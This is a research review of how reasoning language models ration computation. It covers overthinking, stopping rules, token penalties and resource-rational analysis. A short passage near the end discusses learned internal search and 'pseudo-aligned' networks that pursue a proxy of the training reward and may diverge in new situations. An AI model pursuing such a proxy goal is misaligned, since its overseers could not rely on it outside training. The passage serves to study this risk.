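Changing the question order gives a cleaner test. When easy questions carry the most points and hard questions come first, a good policy starts near the end of the exam. The two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly followed the printed order and lost 16 to 19 percentage points compared with the same exams printed with easy questions first. The open models mostly lost nothing. Qwen3-32B, an open model, tended slightly to work backwards (correlation −0.25) and scored 40.7%, against 38.7% when the easy questions came first.

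Telling the models to plan their budget raised coverage in the open models, from 40% to 54% in the longest exams, but did not help them prioritise. They followed the printed order almost as closely as before, and the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. When four of the models had to predict the output of short programs, they also worked in almost exactly the printed order (0.99), and their effort was unrelated to value (0.02).

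Fan and colleagues then gave each question a separate prompt and an equal share of the budget, so the models no longer chose how to divide it. With five questions, the models did 2.6 points better when they divided the budget themselves. With ten, the two methods did about equally well. With 20, all seven models did worse when they divided it themselves, by 5.0 points on average. Separate prompts also remove the distraction of the other questions, so poor rationing doesn't explain the whole gap. But an equal split requires no knowledge of the questions, and a model that rationed well would at least match it.

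Training plausibly explains this. When a model is trained on one problem at a time, each with its own token limit, the tokens it spends on one problem don't reduce the number left for the next. It can therefore be close to optimal for that training without learning to ration tokens across problems.

### Where accuracy peaks

The simplest check on a single question is to cut the reasoning short at many points and see whether the rest was needed. Guan, Li and colleagues did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), using six open-weight models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model wrote 16 chains of reasoning per question. The researchers cut every chain into steps of roughly 256 tokens and, at each cut, had the model write 16 answers from the reasoning so far.

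Let P(k) be the share of correct answers after step k, L(k) the number of thinking tokens up to that point, and n the last step. The peak k* is the earliest cut with the highest measured accuracy. The two measures are then

$$\text{share after the peak}=1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)},\qquad \text{drop}=P(k^*)-P(n).$$

The table gives averages over the six models. The mathematics questions come from MATH-500 and AIME, a hard school competition. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

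| Questions | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Thinking tokens | Tokens after the peak | Drop from the peak, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA | 37.0% | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.03 |

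Thinking roughly doubles accuracy, but on average 64.3% of the tokens come after accuracy first peaks, and accuracy after full thinking is 9.03 points below that peak. MATH-500 has the most tokens after the peak but the smallest drop in accuracy, which is the kind of harmless padding that a reward that doesn't penalize length allows. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 41.1% of its tokens after the peak, while the larger of the two Qwen3 models wrote 74.4%.

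### What hindsight adds

These models would have done better with a third of the tokens if they had stopped at the peak, but this does not show that they behave irrationally. Guan and colleagues locate the peak after seeing the whole chain and grading the answers, while a policy that follows the value of computation has to decide whether to continue without knowing how the reasoning will turn out.

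Sampling noise inflates the peak. Suppose a model's true chance of answering correctly is 70% at each of 32 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the highest of the 32 measured accuracies will average about 91%, so the measured drop would be about 21 points even though the true accuracy never changed. Real questions show less noise, because a model often answers a question correctly every time or never. The noise should matter most where the model is unsure but sometimes guesses right, as on a multiple-choice test, and GPQA does show the largest drop.

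Guan and colleagues checked how their results depend on the number of answers at each cut. With 4 answers, the average drop is 11.07 points and the share of tokens after the peak is 74.7%. With 16, the figures are 9.03 points and 64.3%. Both were still falling at 16, and they do not claim that 16 answers are enough to find the true peak. One remedy would be to locate the peak with half of the answers and measure its accuracy with the other half. In the example with the constant 70%, the drop would then average zero.

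Hindsight distorts the comparison even without noise. Suppose a model's first answer is correct 60% of the time, and checking it fixes half of the wrong answers but spoils a tenth of the correct ones. Checking raises accuracy to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, so if the model can't tell which answers need checking and the gain is worth the extra tokens, it should always check. An observer who knows the solution would pick the better of the two answers each time and reach 80%, six points above the best policy available to the model.

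The same optimal policy also looks wasteful, because on average half of its tokens come after accuracy peaks. Assume that the two stretches are equally long and that the model never succeeds without thinking. In 60% of cases the first answer is correct, so half of the tokens come after the peak. In 20% both answers are wrong, so accuracy peaks at zero before thinking starts and all the tokens come after the peak. In the remaining 20% the check repairs the answer, so no tokens come after the peak. By this measure, every token used on a question that the model never solves is wasted, even if the question was well worth attempting.

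Guan and colleagues also calculated the best results that three kinds of all-knowing stopping rule could achieve with different numbers of tokens. Full thinking gives 72.3% accuracy on this measure.

| What the rule chooses, knowing all the measured accuracies | Tokens allowed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking or none, for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
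| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| A stopping point for each chain of reasoning | 14.2% | about 81% |

Using hindsight to choose which questions to think about gains about one point in accuracy over full thinking, though it could also save more than a quarter of the tokens. Using it to set a token limit for each question gains almost four points. Choosing a separate stopping point for each reasoning chain, which takes the most hindsight, adds about five more. Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of the corresponding hindsight rule. These gaps overstate what a better method could recover, because part of each gap depends on information that nobody could have predicted.

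Some of the decline in accuracy is real. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning at random points, to avoid selecting points where accuracy was high by chance, and collected eight answers at each. They report that accuracy can fall at later points by more than their model of sampling noise predicts. Guan and colleagues found that most late steps leave accuracy unchanged, but that in some stretches more steps lower it than raise it.

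Another problem with forced stops is that the model may keep reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that some models went on reasoning in the answer, after the marker that should end the thinking. Guan and colleagues counted only the thinking tokens before the cut but allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each answer, so any reasoning that moved into the answer would make an early cut look better than it was.

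### Signals a stopping rule could use

A fairer test measures how well a rule can do using only the reasoning so far. The rule's performance depends on whether the model's state contains some information about how much further thinking would help, and several results from 2026 suggest that it does.

The clearest sign that a question is easy for a model is that the model finishes its answer within a small token limit. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B grade-school mathematics problems with a cap of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The model finished on its own in 37.4% of cases. It was correct in 99.0% of those, compared with 31.8% of the cases where the cap cut it off. Part of this gap arises because a truncated response often contains no answer. Even so, a system can use early finishing to decide which questions need a second attempt.

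In the same experiment, thinking added little on easy problems. With thinking off, the model scored 93.1% using an average of 152 tokens. With thinking on, it matched that score only when the cap rose to 2,048 tokens, and it then used 744. Only the software enforced the cap, so the model could not shorten its reasoning to fit.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to read a model's current answer from its activations partway through the reasoning. The probes' confidence closely tracked their accuracy and stayed well calibrated on GPQA, so a system could stop the reasoning once a probe's confidence passed a threshold.

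Huang and colleagues found that a model's own token probabilities can guide it to shorter and more accurate reasoning. Their search keeps four partial chains of reasoning and, at each token, retains those with the highest average log-probability. On 100 problems from MATH-500, it reached 92% accuracy with responses of 2,609 tokens, against 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling. A variant that ranked chains by their latest token alone reached only 79%. In chains that survived the search, the marker that ends the thinking tended to be the model's most probable next token at the point where it appeared.

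The evidence indicates that the model gives higher probability to some short, correct chains, which ordinary sampling often misses. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that models "implicitly know" when to stop. The search computes about four tokens for each one it keeps, so by itself it uses more computation than it saves.

### Stopping rules with a price

Knowing that the current answer is probably correct is not enough to decide whether to stop. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, treat the choice as a metalevel decision process. After each paragraph y of reasoning, let A(y) be the chance that the model would answer correctly if it stopped, and λ the penalty per token. The value of the present position is

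$$V(y)=\max\Big\{A(y),\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(y')-\lambda\,\ell(y')\big]\Big\},$$

where y′ is the reasoning after one more paragraph and ℓ(y′) is that paragraph's length. The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of writing another paragraph and then continuing in the best way. With λ = 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens have to raise the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point.

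Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of giving a correct answer now. In one, a 500-token check will settle the question. In the other, the model is repeating itself without making progress. With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, the check lowers the reward by 0.05 and raises the chance of success by 0.5, so the first chain should continue and the second should stop. A rule that stops above a fixed confidence makes the same decision for both. Ehab and colleagues prove that such a rule can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor, even when it uses the exact value of A(y).

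They trained a small add-on network to make this choice and left the reasoning model unchanged. This shortened responses to mathematics problems by 20% to 60%, with little loss of accuracy. The rule does not use the correct answers when it runs, so this saving is better evidence of avoidable thinking than the distance from a peak. It also shortened the responses of a model already trained with a heavy penalty on length.

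When the penalty was low from the start, the add-on learned to continue to the end almost every time. Training can get stuck in a similar way when agents learn to explore. Ehab and colleagues avoided this by starting with a higher penalty and lowering it in stages. They also removed training problems that the original model didn't finish within 15,000 tokens, so the add-on got no practice at abandoning the longest attempts.

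A model can learn a stopping rule without an add-on. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to produce the marker that ends its reasoning once its answer has stopped changing. The training labels come from finished chains, which is not a problem here because the trained model must predict from only the text so far whether its answer has settled. The method scored 7.03 points higher than a plain cap of 4,096 tokens and used 6.8% fewer tokens. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a trained stopping rule to agents that act in several steps. On a simulated shopping site, one model kept a similar success rate with substantially fewer reasoning tokens, and another succeeded more often.

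### Training a model to value its own thinking

The more ambitious option is to put the price into the reward that shapes the reasoning. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, base their reward on the value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain of thought z earns

$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z).$$

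The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the log-probability that the model π gives the correct answer. The last term deducts a penalty γ, set to 0.1, for each of the chain's l(z) tokens. In every round of training, the model writes four chains for each question. The program discards those that score below the average of the four, and the model learns to imitate the rest.

The experiments use two Llama models trained on science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions. The main comparison is with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning chain that leads to a correct answer, however long. A question counts as easy if the model can answer it correctly without thinking.

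| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Prompted to reason | 34.8% | 262 | 210 | 170 |
| Llama 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| Llama 3B | With a price on tokens | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| Llama 8B | Prompted to reason | 56.4% | 254 | 198 | 151 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| Llama 8B | With a price on tokens | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

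The token penalty cut token use by 23% and 32% compared with STaR, and accuracy was at least as good. With the penalty, the smaller model also learned to use half as many tokens on easy questions as on hard ones. The larger model used 36% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones both with and without the penalty, so the penalty shortened its reasoning on both by about the same proportion.

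Neither model probably came close to the optimum for this reward. As written, the reward subtracts 14.6 for a 146-token chain but adds only 6.9 for raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.1% to 100%. A model that maximised it would hardly ever think. The trained models still think because training ranks four sampled chains against each other and rarely compares them with no chain. Because the reward uses the logarithm of the probability, it also treats an increase from 1% to 2% the same as one from 50% to 100%, although the second produces far more correct answers.

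The reduction in tokens carried over to new subjects, but its effect on accuracy was less certain. On MMLU-CF, a broad knowledge test that neither model had trained on, De Sabbata and colleagues measured 36% fewer tokens than STaR for the smaller model and 28% fewer for the larger. Accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5% in the smaller model and fell from 40.2% to 36.4% in the larger. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the larger model's drop could be chance or a real loss.

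### Penalties on long reasoning

Several methods from 2025 train models that already reason at length to be brief. Huang and colleagues compared these methods with their own on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Their method replaces two of the eight responses in each GRPO group with chains found by a search for high-probability reasoning, without adding a penalty.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
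|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.6% | 3,871 | 37.1% | 12,540 |
| LC-R1 (length compression) | 87.3% | 2,076 | 35.7% | 7,458 |
| AdaptThink (learns when to think) | 88.9% | 2,199 | 35.0% | 7,807 |
| Efficient Reasoning (length penalty) | 89.8% | 2,408 | 36.2% | 7,501 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 92.0% | 3,219 | 38.4% | 10,123 |
| GRPO with searched chains | 93.0% | 2,141 | 38.0% | 6,583 |

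The three brevity methods shortened responses on MATH-500 by 38% to 46% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 4.3 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy one would give up to save tokens. LC-R1 lost 4.3 points and saved about 1,800 tokens, which makes sense only for someone willing to lose 2.4 points per thousand tokens saved. On AIME 2025, the losses amount to less than one question out of 30.

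The last row suggests that the losses are avoidable. When its training groups included chains found by search, the model wrote responses about as short as LC-R1's and was nearly six points more accurate on MATH-500. A length penalty can only favour short chains that the model happens to write, so it lowers accuracy if few of those are good. The search gave the model better short chains to learn from. Setting the right length penalty is therefore only part of the solution. The bandit agents had a similar problem, because they stopped exploring before they had learned to use what they found.

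These comparisons all come from mathematics, and a penalty learned there may not suit other work. Ehab and colleagues warn that retraining a model for brevity can degrade its performance on unfamiliar tasks, and that nobody understands well how such models generalise. A fixed penalty also trains the model to make one trade-off between tokens and accuracy, when a quick question and a difficult proof may need different ones. One alternative is to let the user set the trade-off. De Sabbata and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, lets the user control the length of its reasoning. The user then has to judge when more reasoning is worthwhile.

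Neither the exam study nor the truncation study tested the closed flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most of the models they tested have 32 billion parameters or fewer. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest tested, covered fewer questions than the average open model in the 20-question exams, and they lost the most when hard questions with few points came first.

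## Can we predict how a trained agent will use computation?

If training pushes a network towards the best policy for its objective, we can predict how the agent will use computation by working out that policy before training. This method suits small agents whose training the researchers fully control. Reasoning language models are harder to predict, because their reward usually doesn't penalize using more tokens and nobody can list all the tasks they were trained on. Two 2026 papers still explain these models' reasoning as a trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of thinking further. Neither paper set the weight of the drawbacks in advance, which limits what their explanations can prove.

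### What goes into a forecast

A forecaster has to specify the task distribution, the reward, the penalty for computation, the horizon, and the computations the agent can run. Together these define a metalevel decision process. Solving it gives the best policy, which a well-trained agent should come close to.

Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a known option and one with an unknown success rate, the known option is worth 0.55 in some episodes and 0.7 in others, and the agent can see which. With a penalty of 0.02 per simulation, the best policy simulates exactly once in the 0.55 episodes and never in the 0.7 episodes. With a penalty of 0.01, it also simulates in the 0.7 episodes, 1.83 times on average. We can calculate these numbers before training and then test them against the trained agent's behaviour.

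The forecast assumes that the network has enough capacity and that training finds the optimum. The deep Q-network tested by Callaway and colleagues achieved only half of the possible gain from simulating, although its reward included the correct penalty for simulating. Forecasting is also difficult because the five ingredients are often unknown.

| Ingredient | Small agent that pays for simulations | Reasoning language model | Person in an experiment |
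|---|---|---|---|
| Task distribution | Chosen by the designer | Partly known to the developer | A lifetime of experience, and evolution |
| Reward | Chosen by the designer | Often 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | Payment, plus unknown personal goals |
| Price of computation | Chosen by the designer | Usually none, but a limit on length | Guessed, or fitted to behaviour |
| Horizon | Chosen by the designer | Usually one problem at a time | Unclear |
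| Available computations | A short list | Any next token | Guessed from earlier experiments |

### A method from psychology

The psychologist John Anderson proposed this kind of prediction for people in 1990 and called it rational analysis. The researcher specifies a person's goals, models the environment the mind has adapted to, and makes as few assumptions as possible about limits on computation. The researcher then derives the optimal behaviour and compares it with experiments. If the prediction is wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

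Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that limits on computation are too important to leave out. Their version adds a set H of procedures that a brain could carry out and a cost for each one. The predicted procedure is

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]\Big),$$

where u is the value of the resulting decision, and the cost covers the time and mental resources that the procedure takes away from later decisions. This is the metalevel objective again, applied to whole procedures instead of single steps.

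Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, development and learning have already solved most of this equation, leaving people with procedures that are easy to run, so they don't have to solve it in their heads. Training does the same for a network. Their account also allows that a person with limited information about their environment may use the best procedure for their own experience and still do badly elsewhere, like a network trained on too few tasks.

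The method can reveal poor use of computation if the experimenter sets the goal. In one type of experiment, people judge at their own pace whether more dots are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Researchers derived how much evidence maximises this rate, and Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than that before they decide.

### Switching strategies without a price

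Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether language models adapt their reasoning to a problem's demands even though no reward penalises computation. Each problem lists a set of trials, and each trial gives the values of some variables and an output, all 0 or 1. Two of the variables determine the output through a given logical rule, such as "1 only if both are 1", and the model has to find which two.

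The model can test each pair of variables against all the trials, which requires keeping track of only one pair at a time. Or it can go through the trials one by one and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit, which requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs. Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 problems with 3 to 16 variables and ten logical rules. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and non-thinking versions of a Qwen3 model. Another language model classified the strategy in each response, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 100.

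Both the thinking and the non-thinking models mostly tested pairs when there were very few variables, and moved towards elimination when there were more. In a regression, the number of possible pairs was the main predictor of elimination (pseudo-R² 0.147 on its own). Adding the number of trials and its interaction with the number of pairs raised the pseudo-R² only to 0.160, so most of the variation in strategy remains unexplained.

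The models used elimination less when the rule was XOR (1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1) or its opposite, and the Qwen models almost never used it for these rules. Hu and colleagues explain this as the best use of resources, because XOR trials rule out pairs slowly, so tracking the remaining pairs takes more effort than it saves.

A small calculation shows how much this explanation depends on unmeasured computational demands. Suppose there are 16 variables, which make 120 pairs, and eight of the variables are 1 in a trial. Under the rule "both are 1", an output of 1 leaves 28 pairs and an output of 0 leaves 92. Under XOR, an output of 1 leaves 64 pairs and an output of 0 leaves 56. If every pair is equally likely to be correct, an average of about 77 pairs remain after a trial under the first rule and about 60 under XOR. XOR trials therefore eliminate more pairs on average, though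 one XOR trial eliminates at most 64 pairs, compared with 92 under the first rule. If the models had preferred elimination for XOR, the same theory could have explained that too.

Hu and colleagues infer from the models' behaviour that the models balance gain against cost, and conclude that resource rationality emerges without a reward for saving computation. But they never specify or fit a cost for either strategy, and a reward for correct answers alone could also favour the switch if testing dozens of pairs one by one leads to more mistakes. They also suggest an alternative explanation, that the length of the reasoning may reflect the limits of attention in holding intermediate results.

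### Giving up and persisting

Harder problems take people longer and make reasoning models write more. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed public data on three sets of problems to ask whether people and models also treat their own failures alike. The main set, H-ARC, has 400 visual puzzles with 4,091 human attempts. Six open-weight reasoning models each gave one response per puzzle, and four of them provided most of the evidence on H-ARC.

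Across puzzles, the models' reasoning length correlated weakly with human solving time (0.16 to 0.30). Wang found that the models' failed attempts were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, while people's failed attempts were slightly shorter than their successful ones.

Much of the difference in length between the models' failed and successful attempts arises because the models tend to fail on harder puzzles, which also get longer reasoning. Wang therefore compared attempts at the same puzzle. In this comparison, people's failures were about 21% shorter than their successes, while the models' failures were about 26% longer. The same contrast appeared on a set of problems about everyday physics and social situations. On a third set, the models' successes were longer than their failures in the same comparison, but each model made only five to eight errors.

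To explain the contrast, Wang uses the myopic value of computation, which compares the expected improvement from one more unit of thought with its cost. People may stop early because they expect little progress or because their time is valuable. A model may continue because it expects more progress from another step, or because its training rewarded features of long responses for their own sake. Wang raises this effect of reward only as a possibility. Wang neither sets the value and cost in advance nor fits them afterwards, so the formula describes what an explanation would need, but the analysis doesn't test one.

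We can't identify the cost from whether failures take longer than successes. Suppose each minute of work on a puzzle solves it with probability 0.2, and people keep working until they succeed or run out of time. If everyone has ten minutes, the average success takes 3.8 minutes and every failure takes ten. If half of them have only one minute and the rest still have ten, the average success takes 3.3 minutes and the average failure 2.1. Nobody gives up early in either case, yet failures take longer than successes on average in the first case and less time in the second.

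The human data don't identify the participants, so nobody can check whether a mixture of hurried and patient people produced the pattern. The model data are also limited. They include only one response per model and puzzle, so comparing responses to the same puzzle means comparing different models, which doesn't show that any one model writes more when it fails. On the third set of problems, DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate thinking stage, also wrote more when it was wrong, so training a model to reason may not be the only cause.

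Agreement between models and people about which problems take longer is even weaker evidence. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two open-weight OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and concluded that the setting does not change how closely their token use matches human effort. If that holds more widely, we can't use the match to infer how much weight a model gives to saving tokens.

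### When the cost is fitted afterwards

For any way of choosing computations, we can invent costs that make it optimal. We can make every computation the agent runs free and make every other computation cost more than the largest possible gain. Free information can't make an ideal reasoner's decision worse on average, so the agent loses nothing by running the free computations and should avoid the others. Costs chosen to fit the behaviour in this way don't explain it.

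Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, object that resource-rational analysis doesn't limit what researchers may count as a constraint. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue more narrowly that researchers can use the method to choose between models that share the same constraints, but not to settle what the constraints are.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers have to base the assumed constraints on evidence or test them separately. They treat optimality as a working assumption for generating hypotheses, and concede that successful predictions can show only that the assumption is useful. Poor performance may come from a poor strategy or from limited resources. Assuming a good strategy lets the researcher estimate the resources, but the same data then can't show that the strategy was good.

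A fitted penalty per simulation is much more informative if it must be the same for every problem. If an agent runs exactly one simulation whenever the known option is worth 0.55, its behaviour is optimal at any penalty between about 0.019 and 0.058. Every penalty in that range implies that the agent should never simulate when the known option is worth 0.7, so if it does simulate there, no single penalty explains both choices. A researcher can therefore fit the penalty on one set of problems and test it on another.

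With trained agents, researchers can set the penalty on computation in the reward instead of fitting it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) cites De Sabbata and colleagues' training method as evidence that resource-rational principles can work in language models. The method's penalty on tokens shortened the models' reasoning, as the theory predicts, but the trained models still wrote far more than the best policy for that reward would.

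### What the objective leaves open

Even a correctly specified objective may have several equally good policies. When a reward ignores length, we can predict only the minimum length, because padding doesn't change the reward. The model's earlier behaviour may determine how much padding it adds. A small penalty per token doesn't fully solve this. At 0.00001 per token, 500 useless tokens reduce the reward by only 0.005, and training may be too noisy to correct such a small loss.

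The objective also does little to determine behaviour in situations that never arise in training. With a penalty of 0.02 per simulation, the best policy in the simulation example never runs a second one, so a well-trained agent gets almost no practice with two results. If a user supplies a second result without the penalty, the training objective doesn't determine how the agent will respond. Models trained on one problem at a time may face a similar situation in an exam with a shared token budget.

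The best policy also does not determine how the network computes it. One network might search through possible plans at every decision, while another makes the same choices by reacting to a few learned cues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that training can favour internal search, because a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. For a puzzle that takes ten yes-or-no moves, a search has to store only the rules, but it may have to compare 1,024 plans each time. A stored table gives the answer in one lookup but needs an entry for every starting position.

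The 2019 paper suggests that penalising running time might make learned search less likely. Lieder and Griffiths similarly expect that counting mental effort "will almost invariably favor a simple heuristic" over calculating the best trade-off each time. They add that long deliberation is still best when accuracy matters enough and thinking improves it enough. The two arguments are compatible, since one is about how much a network can store and the other about how long it can compute.

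We can't tell from either argument which algorithm a particular network has learned. Taufeeque and colleagues had to look inside the Sokoban agent to see how it built its routes, because they could not have distinguished its method from a search by watching its moves alone.

The difference matters when the tasks change. A network that searches may be pursuing a proxy for the training reward that gives similar results during training. The 2019 paper calls such networks pseudo-aligned and warns that a time penalty could favour them if representing the full objective takes more computation. A penalty added to discourage internal search could then select a network that pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

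### Three predictions to test

We could test this by training copies of a small network to choose between the unknown option and a known one worth 0.55 or 0.7, with a penalty of 0.02 per simulation for some copies and 0.01 for others. Each group should simulate as often as the best policy for its penalty, for both values of the known option. Training the same network to copy the optimal policy would show whether it has enough capacity. The prediction fails if the network can copy that policy but settles on clearly different numbers of simulations when trained on reward.

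The second prediction concerns a reasoning model trained with a penalty of 0.00001 per token, so 1,000 more tokens are worth using only if they raise accuracy by at least one percentage point. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random to measure how much additional computation helps, and a similar experiment can test whether the model stops at the right time. Among the runs still going after 2,000 tokens, the experimenter would stop a random half and ask for short answers, and let the others finish. If the others use 3,000 more tokens on average, they should be at least three points more accurate. A smaller gain would refute the prediction by showing that the model thinks too long. Making the model write 1,000 more tokens after it has chosen to stop should raise accuracy by at most one point, and a larger gain would show that it stops too early.

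The third tests whether models ration a shared token budget badly because they were trained on single problems. One copy of a model gets further training on exams with a shared token budget and random point values, while another copy gets the same amount of training on separate problems. On new exams, the first copy should put more effort into valuable questions and follow the printed order less, while the second should change little. If the first copy still ignores point values after its exam scores have stopped improving, the prediction from the training objective is wrong. If both copies improve equally, training on single problems was not the cause.
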